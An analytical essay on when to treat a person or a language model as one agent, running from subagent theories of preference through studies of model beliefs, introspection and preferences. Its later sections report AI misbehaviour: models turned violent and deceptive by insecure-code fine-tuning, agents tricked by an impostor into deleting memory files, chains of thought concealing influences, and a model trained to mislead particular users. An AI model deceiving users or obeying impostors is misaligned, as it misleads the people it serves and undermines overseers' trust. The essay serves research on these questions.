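John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives a mathematical reason to model some systems as several agents. Wentworth points out that a system with incomplete preferences can be impossible to exploit even though it has no utility function. People often overlook this when they conclude from arguments like the money pump that anyone who can't be exploited must have one.

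Imagine a man who prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and likes a pizza with both best. He won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, even for free, so nobody can take his money by trading him in circles. But no utility function fits him. If it scored one of the two pizzas higher, he would swap the other for it, and if it scored them equally, he would be willing to swap either way.

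A committee of two fits him easily. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change only if it makes neither member worse off. It will add pepperoni to a plain pizza, but it won't replace pepperoni with mushrooms, because the pepperoni member's score would fall from 1 to 0. Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle, though some preferences need more than two members.

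A committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, even though they look the same from outside. Financial markets also have preferences that depend on the past, because what a market does depends on which traders have become rich. So a market has no utility function, even if every trader has one. Wentworth thinks people's choices also depend on their past, and suggests that a committee may describe them better than a single utility function.

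A reviewer of the post objected that the result seems to come entirely from the need for unanimity. Suppose each member could retaliate by ruining any pizza that didn't have its favourite topping. A pizza with just one topping would then always end up plain, even though the members' preferences hadn't changed. The reviewer also worried that if we are free to choose both the members and the rules, we can describe almost any behaviour as the work of a committee. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer subagents from behaviour alone. The model also doesn't predict what the man would order in a restaurant, where he starts with neither topping.

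Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* revisits his argument. A committee may not last, partly because its members would want to make deals. Suppose one proposal would give the first member 3 units and take 1 from the second, and another would do the opposite. The committee would reject each proposal on its own, but accepting both would leave each member 2 units better off. The more of these deals the members can make and keep, the more the committee will behave like a single agent.

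### Protectors and competing habits

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* gives a more psychological account, based partly on Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy. Sotala describes akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as disagreement between subagents. One subagent makes ordinary plans, and others, called protectors, override it when they expect a past disaster to happen again.

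In Sotala's example, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was dangerous, so a protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult, he takes on far too much. A second protector therefore keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Eric probably feels that he is failing to act sensibly. Sotala thinks Eric's behaviour can still be coherent overall, because each protector prevents something that it treats as worse.

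Habits compete in a similar way. Sotala draws on a theory that different brain systems send "bids" for actions to the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in choosing between them, and that the strongest bid suppresses the others. Someone trying to stop looking at his phone when bored may keep doing it for weeks before a new habit becomes strong enough to suppress the old one.

This helps explain why some changes are easy. If you tell someone he could do his chores faster in a different order, he will probably just say "oh" and switch. Sotala thinks change is difficult when a powerful protector expects it to be dangerous, or when a person has no time or energy to try anything new.

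The account is less convincing when Sotala says that someone who can't drop a bad habit doesn't really know that dropping it would be a good idea, because some of his subsystems remain unconvinced. If the only evidence that they are unconvinced is the habit itself, this explains nothing. Norby made the same complaint about fragments. A prediction based on Eric's history would be more informative. For example, we might expect him to find it hardest to refuse people who resemble his parents, and easier after several people have taken a refusal well.

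### When subagents explain more than conflicting beliefs

Magellan has two conflicting maps of his town and uses whichever comes to mind to get where he is going. He doesn't have a separate set of goals for each map, and no part of him is trying to make the streets parallel. One agent with conflicting beliefs is enough to explain his behaviour, and dividing him into two subagents would add nothing to the explanation.

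Subagents could explain more if the parts of a mind had different aims, kept them for a long time and found new ways to pursue them. Suppose Ruth resolves to stop rechecking and deletes her copy of Daniel's sheet. Ten minutes later, she asks him to send it again and tells him the file was damaged. The next week, she gives Priya the sheets to stop herself looking at them, then finds a reason to visit Priya's desk. A single doubt about Daniel's arithmetic would explain the checking, but not her efforts to prevent it.

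Even this wouldn't prove that Ruth contains two agents. She might have one set of aims whose strength changes as the sheet gets closer, as it does for someone who plans to wait for $100 but then takes $50. Before favouring the subagent explanation, we would want evidence that each part has its own information as well as its own aims. If Ruth sincerely couldn't explain her visits to Priya's desk, but they stopped as soon as someone else had checked the sheet, that would be some evidence of a part with an aim she didn't know about.

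Sotala quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who was getting sleepy while working on a problem and made himself angry enough to continue by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. The rival had never been interested in that kind of problem. Minsky described this as one part of his mind, Work, using another, Anger, to hold off a third, Sleep. He thought such tricks were necessary because if one part of a mind could simply switch off tiredness or hunger, the person would soon die. This explains well why self-control is so indirect, but we could also say that one man knew he was sleepy and did something about it, as he might have done by making coffee.

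### Deciding whether to treat someone as one agent

The argument against the one-agent model fails because its first premise is too strict. A model used to predict or explain a person only has to be good enough for that purpose, and a one-agent model can be, even if the person has contradictory beliefs. Some of the model's assumptions about the person may still fail while others hold, so it is worth checking which ones a particular use depends on.

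Suppose Ruth's manager looks at three months of records. Ruth received 60 sheets from Daniel and 60 from other people. She rechecked 54 of Daniel's and 6 of the others.

The further ahead the manager wants to predict, the more he needs to know about Ruth. Her habit of rechecking has been steady for three months, so he can expect it to continue next week. To predict next year, he would need to know, for example, whether the habit weakens as her memory of the botched invoice fades.

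The manager should also find out whether one set of beliefs and aims fits what Ruth does in different situations. If a check costs 10 units and she thinks each sheet has a 2% chance of being wrong, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than 10/0.02 = 500 units. If she rechecks the large accounts and leaves the petty cash alone, that one credence explains both choices. But if she also rechecks the petty cash, where an error would cost only 50 units, she would have to think that at least one sheet in five was wrong. That would be hard to reconcile with her relying on Daniel's figures in a meeting about the large accounts. In that case the manager would do better with an access table, which lists what she relies on in each situation.

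Ruth's reports about herself need to be tested separately. Suppose she said on 20 days that she wouldn't recheck Daniel's sheet, then rechecked it on 17 of them. She rechecks his sheets 90% of the time overall and 85% of the time after saying she won't, so the manager learns almost nothing from her saying it. She might be much more reliable about other things. If the accounts are ready by four 19 times out of 20 when she says they will be, he should believe her about deadlines.

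How careful he needs to be depends on how much a mistake would matter. If he is deciding who should share an office, he can take Ruth's word that she trusts Daniel, because it won't matter much if she is wrong. If he is thinking of cancelling the firm's second check on Daniel's sheets because Ruth says nobody needs to look at them twice, he should rely on the 54 sheets instead of her word.

Given these records, and if Ruth leaves the petty cash alone, the manager can treat her as one agent who wants accurate accounts and has some doubt about Daniel's. He should stop assuming that her statement that she trusts Daniel reflects everything she believes about him. He has no reason to suppose that she contains subagents unless she begins to repeatedly delete the sheets and then ask for them back.

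## Whether a language model's words and actions come from one agent

Ruth's manager knows that his records all describe the same Ruth, but anyone who keeps similar records of a language model has to ask which agent they describe. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose Ruth's firm uses an assistant built on such a model to check Daniel's sheets. While the model answers Ruth, it is also answering thousands of strangers. If it tells Ruth that a sheet is almost certainly right and tells Priya that the same sheet looks doubtful, one agent may have contradicted itself, or two agents may have disagreed.

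### Weights, conversations and characters

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, billions of numbers that determine which token it predicts. After training, the weights normally stay the same, whoever is using the model. Philosophers have proposed several things that could count as the agent Ruth is dealing with.

| Candidate | What it would be in Ruth's case | An objection |
|---|---|---|
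| The weights | The trained model, whoever is using it | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| The hardware | The chips that process her messages | Her messages may go to several data centres, and each chip serves many people |
| The virtual instance | The model running on her conversation, on whatever chips | The provider may switch models halfway through |
| The thread | Her whole conversation, including any switches | It may join together models that have little in common |
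| The character | The helpful assistant that the model presents | A prompt can replace it with a different one |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argued that people talk to the thread, which he thinks is a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. This is Dennett's test for belief without Dennett's claim that passing the test is all there is to believing. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

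The weights seem to Chalmers a poor candidate for the agent because they are abstract, don't change during a conversation and can produce very different behaviour. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because a conversation may not stay on the same machine. One of Ruth's messages might be processed in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) argues that threads, if they exist at all, exist one token at a time. The author expects, without having tried it, that a text would still make sense if its tokens came alternately from two different models. Jonathan Birch similarly argued that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next.

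Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that much more than the transcript carries over. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them at every later token. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these stored results (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). Some of what they carry looks like an intention. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the second line, and steered the line towards that ending.

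If the provider switched models after "His hunger", the new model would receive the words but not the plan. It would process the transcript from the start and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds in succession, which favours the virtual instance over the thread. They accept that moving the same model to another server is different, because the model rebuilds nearly identical internal states from the transcript.

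Their argument is convincing when the two models are very different. But people also lose track of a sentence and finish it differently, and we don't conclude that a new person has taken over. If the second model is a light revision of the first and rebuilds almost everything, we seem to gain little by counting two agents.

The remaining candidate, the character, has become more plausible since 2023. That year, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. On that view, a model could play a huge number of characters, and each seemed too fleeting to be an agent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also say that models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, but they add that later training draws out and refines a particular one, the Assistant.

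Some of the evidence that characters are stable was found by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues gave a model extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave violent and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. Other researchers later found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to an "evil" character. Adding activity along that direction produced the bad behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. So the training seems to have made an already available character more likely to appear.

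Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list: a character within one conversation, and that character across every conversation in which the model adopts it. They describe a direction in one model's activity that tracked how much it favoured a task. When the model played the ordinary assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played the evil character, the direction was strongly active for phishing, so the preference seems to belong to the character rather than to the weights.

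The most useful candidate depends on what Ruth wants to predict. The weights matter most for predicting how much the assistant knows about tax law, and the character matters most for predicting whether it would help her fake an invoice. If she told it this morning that Daniel's sheet covers only half of March, she needs to know whether she is still in the same conversation to predict whether it will take that into account.

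### One belief behind sixteen answers

Any agent should behave as if it had one set of beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could represent a model's belief about a question. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher. For each case they asked for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale, and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

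They then looked for a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, to represent the model's degree of belief. If *p* is the chance that the model says yes to a particular decision, they assumed that

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z*/(1 − *z*)).

Each decision has its own *α* and *β*, but all decisions must share the same *z*. Because *β* must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

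Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two randomly chosen cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a hypothetical model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. The bet wins 2 units if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, so at 60% it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units on average. Anyone who wanted the most units on average should accept the bet at any probability above one-third.

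The refusal doesn't show that the model has no belief. Suppose it usually accepts such bets only when *z* is above 0.7, and *β* is 5. It would accept about 10% of the time at *z* = 0.6 and about 94% of the time at *z* = 0.8. An observer who knew this could predict the model's bets from its belief quite accurately, even though the model would be forgoing units it could expect to win. The problem would be in how the model turns its belief into a decision, or it might just be risk-averse, as many people are.

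Weaker models were inconsistent in this way. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. When the choice was described as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models. The strongest models are more consistent by this measure than the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on another, although the tasks were different.

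A system doesn't have to be an agent for a single number to predict everything it does in this test. A formula that estimated the risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, and compared it with whatever threshold the doctor set, would pass perfectly. The test is also limited to yes-or-no questions that a model answers once. Two results count against treating the models as mere formulas. The strongest models passed in all three areas, and the predictions held for areas and wordings that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting.

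They also tested which candidate the belief belongs to. They had a model reason about a case several times from the same starting point, without giving a number, and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. If the belief belonged entirely to the weights, the answers should vary as much within one line of reasoning as between different ones. If the reasoning determined the belief, nearly all the variation should be between different lines of reasoning.

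The result was about halfway. Suppose the averages for different lines of reasoning vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers within each line also vary by 10. The share that goes with the reasoning is then 10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5, which is roughly what Smolin and Wilder found. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers from the same line. (They tried this on only two models, neither of them among the strongest.)

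A person who changes her mind as she thinks is still the same person. But a language model can hold five conversations at once and reach a different answer in each, with no knowledge in any of them of the other four, which a person can't do. Separate conversations with one model are therefore more like conversations with five people who had the same education.

### Information that does not guide action

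The man who tried to check his email in a power cut had the information he needed but didn't use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues looked for similar failures in gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model had to move through a maze printed as text, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The whole maze was visible at every step.

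The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the model's situation from its internal activity. Before the model had done any reasoning, the probes correctly identified every time whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They identified its exact square only 35% of the time, but came within one square 96% of the time, so the internal activity contained most of the information. The researchers also asked the model directly. In three cases, it correctly answered that the way was blocked and then walked into the wall anyway.

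We can't tell how often this happens from three cases picked as illustrations. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned and asked it six questions about its situation along the way. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Something other than a mistake about its surroundings must have changed the move in those 66 cases, unless the model was wrong about something they didn't ask.

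They also measured a "belief–action gap", which is the value the model lost by not taking the move that was best given what the probes read. If the best move was worth 5 on average and the model took one worth 3, the gap was 2. The average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned, although the probes had become worse at reading the model's position.

This seems to show that reasoning helps a model act on what it knows, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers had to infer the model's values from its moves, and those values predicted its moves only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. A vaguer reading of the model's position could also shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many possible squares tends to make the four moves look equally good.

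Agents that run for days can also fail to do what they say they will. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and files. One agent, Ash, had done something wrong, and a researcher used this to demand one sacrifice after another. Ash said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again whenever somebody addressed it.

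If Ruth did this, we would suspect that she didn't mean it or had no self-control. Neither explanation fits Ash, which couldn't mute the channel or stop processing messages, so every new message started it again. Its statement was false as a prediction, but its failure to stop is not evidence that it had a competing aim. Predicting whether an agent will keep its word therefore requires first checking whether it is able to.

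Ash also said it had deleted its record of the researcher. It had removed his name from its files, but the current conversation still contained everything, and it later acknowledged knowing him. On another occasion, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, Ash noticed that the account number was wrong and refused him. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its memory files when he told it to. An access table with one row for each channel describes this well.

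None of the candidates in the table fits Ash well. Three other agents in the study ran on the same weights, so the weights can't be what made it Ash. Ash wasn't a single conversation either, because its files carried its instructions and memories from one conversation to the next. The most natural candidate is the whole arrangement of model, files and accounts, but no single body of information guided everything that arrangement did.

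### Whether a model can explain its own answers

Researchers can trace some of a model's computation directly, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their shoppers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum's approximate size, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

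The model's explanation of how it added resembles a shopper's praise for the knit of identical stockings. Both explanations are false, and both are what an outsider would have guessed. The comparison is weaker in two respects. The shopper has felt the stockings and remembers doing so, but the model may have had nothing comparable to consult. Its training text contains many explanations of how people add and none of how it adds. Also, "How did you work that out?" is often a request for a method, so the model may have given the kind of answer most people asking would want.

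Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, in text called a chain of thought, but this text can leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

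The stocking experiment could show only that position had influenced the choices of a group. With a language model, experimenters can ask the same model the same question repeatedly, with and without the hint, and so tell whether the hint affected its answers to that question. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint doesn't necessarily contain an invented reason, because it may merely be short. It resembles confabulation more closely if it argues for the professor's answer on other grounds without mentioning him.

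Okcu and colleagues tested chain of thought differently, by interrupting the model at many points in its reasoning and making it choose a move at once. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in the text, the choice had settled before the statement, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

It is tempting to conclude that the rest of the text is for show, but the same researchers have evidence against this. They took reasoning that the model had written in one situation and attached it to another. The model then gave the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had actually made in the current situation 13–17%. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice also changed its mind nearly every time, unless it was already very confident. So the text influences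 the decision even though it announces the decision late. (The settling point is also something they could identify only in hindsight. A choice that might still have changed, but happened not to, counts as settled.)

A chain of thought differs from human confabulation because it comes before the answer and helps to produce it. The shoppers explained themselves after choosing, so nothing they said could have affected the choice. A chain of thought is more like the inner speech a person uses to keep track of a sum. How much it reveals may depend on how hard the task is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, thought that the models of the time struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their intention. But a model that can pick an answer without writing anything down does not need to mention a hint.

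Some experiments test whether models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a particular word, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated exchange, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected the thought and named the word about 20% of the time, and it rarely reported a thought when he had added none.

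In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for saying it. People in the choice blindness experiments did much the same when they defended a photograph they had rejected. But the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state, so it had actually checked that state. Lindsey had altered what the model checked, whereas nobody had altered the people's memories.

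A third approach borrows the method Morris and colleagues used to study people choosing homes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between things such as flats according to randomly chosen weightings. The models never saw these weightings written down, but they could report them fairly accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. Because the weightings were random, the models could not have guessed them from common beliefs about what people look for in a flat, but they might have worked them out by running through imaginary choices.

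Smolin and Wilder's results suggest the same. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. So a model may be able to report what it believes about a patient's kidneys and how much weight it gives natural light, and still be wrong about how it does addition. People's reports about themselves were also accurate in some ways and wrong in others in the studies of homes and stockings.

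### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model's choices come from one agent, they should fit one ordering of preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving someone's life. They then fitted utilities to the choices, allowing for some randomness. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer circular preferences, and their utilities for gambles came closer to what the expected-utility theorem requires. The researchers concluded that models develop coherent values as they get larger, including some that nobody intended.

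Other studies have found that models' stated preferences change easily. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys that claim to measure which culture's values a model shares. Small changes in how a question was presented altered the answers, and a model's position on one set of issues did little to predict its position on others.

Both findings could be right, because averages can be coherent when single answers are not. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 90% of the time. If we ask it to choose between a holiday and a pay rise in both orders, it chooses the holiday 90% of the time in one order and 10% in the other, or 50% overall. A utility function that scores the two options equally fits that average perfectly, but it predicts a single answer no better than a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which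 is sensible if a fixed position bias is just noise, but this measures only what remains after the bias cancels out.

A forced choice can also create a preference where there was none. If a model would treat two people's lives as equally valuable when given that option, making it choose between them thousands of times may produce a small, meaningless preference for one. And if preferences belong to characters, as the experiment with phishing emails suggests, then Mazeika and colleagues may have measured the Assistant's utilities, which would reveal little about the preferences the same weights produce in another role.

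A 2026 study asked a related question about mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's errors into a systematic part and an erratic part. For numerical answers,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right figure for an invoice is £100. A model that always answers £110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. One that answers £90 half the time and £110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but only the first gives a consistent answer. Researchers have measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They found that it grew as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but often no more coherent on hard tasks, and sometimes less.

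This fits with Smolin and Wilder's finding that different lines of reasoning lead a model to different beliefs, since a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to change direction. It needn't conflict with the results of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models for quick choices, because a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still fail to pursue any goal consistently over an hour's work.

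Whether a model's errors are systematic or random is not a reliable sign of whether it has aims. A clock that is always seven minutes slow makes systematic errors but has no aims. A beginner at darts is trying to hit the board even when the throws land all over the wall.

### Why beliefs and goals are hard to attribute

Smith and colleagues use what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions to explain the difficulty. If we know two of these, we can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. We can see what an animal does, and we know roughly what it wants, because most animals want food, safety and mates, so we can infer what it believes. We see only a language model's output. Researchers disagree about what it wants, if it wants anything, so its beliefs and desires are both unknown.

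Suppose the firm's assistant tells Ruth that a sheet with an obvious error is correct, but tells Priya that the same sheet is wrong. There are at least four possible explanations for this.

| What the model aims at | What it believes about the sheet | Why it says the sheet is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A true answer | It is correct | Something Ruth wrote misled it |
| Ruth's approval | It is wrong | Ruth seemed confident |
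| Playing the part she set up | Nothing definite | She began by describing a careless clerk |
| Nothing | Nothing definite | Training left it with a habit of agreeing |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's aims, and their proof applies to language models too. People interpret one another's behaviour using shared assumptions, but we are much less justified in making those assumptions about models.

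Experimenters can do things with models that they can't do with people, such as asking again with one detail changed. If the assistant corrects the error as soon as Ruth sounds doubtful, the explanation about approval becomes more plausible. But Smith and colleagues point out that changing the prompt may change more than the experimenter intended. The new wording might alter what the model believes or cue it to play a different role. Either effect is hard to distinguish from a model hiding a belief it has kept throughout.

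Often the clearest evidence that someone is lying is that she acts against what she says. A model in an ordinary chat only produces text, so if it asserts something in one place and denies it in another, there is no separate action to show which it believes. An agent such as Ash can also delete a file or fail to, but its actions may reflect a simple trained response. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, and it would be odd to suppose that the model wanted Alice to believe anything.

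Perhaps we could look for beliefs inside the model instead. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet important conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. But finding a belief in a model's internal activity doesn't settle whose belief it is. Beckmann and Butlin mention a direction in that activity that seemed to mark whether the model represented a claim as true or false, but turned out to depend on the character the model was playing.

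### What the assumption risks

Someone who assumes too much unity will rely too heavily on evidence from one situation when judging another. If the assistant behaves well in a thousand tests, that is good evidence about the Assistant character in similar conditions. It is weaker evidence about the same weights after extra training on insecure code, which produced a model that behaved quite differently. Ash refused to obey an impostor in one channel, but that did not protect it in the next. People may also see lies where there are none. If Ruth decides that the assistant deceived her about Daniel's sheet, she will look for its motive, when something in her message may have misled it.

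Assuming too little unity is also dangerous. Anyone who dismisses every odd output as noise or role play could miss a model that pursues the same unwanted aim in many situations. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so testing a model for it requires attributing some beliefs to the model. Their results suggest that attributing beliefs to capable models is often reasonable.

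Perhaps the most common mistake is to treat separate conversations with a model as independent checks. Suppose the assistant overlooks 10% of the errors in Daniel's sheets, and Ruth has five conversations check each sheet. If the conversations erred independently, all five would miss a given error only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But they share the same weights, so some errors may escape all of them. If half of the errors the assistant overlooks are ones the model can never detect, all five conversations will miss about one error in twenty, and opening more won't reduce that. Ruth would gain more by asking Priya to look at the sheet than by opening a sixth conversation.
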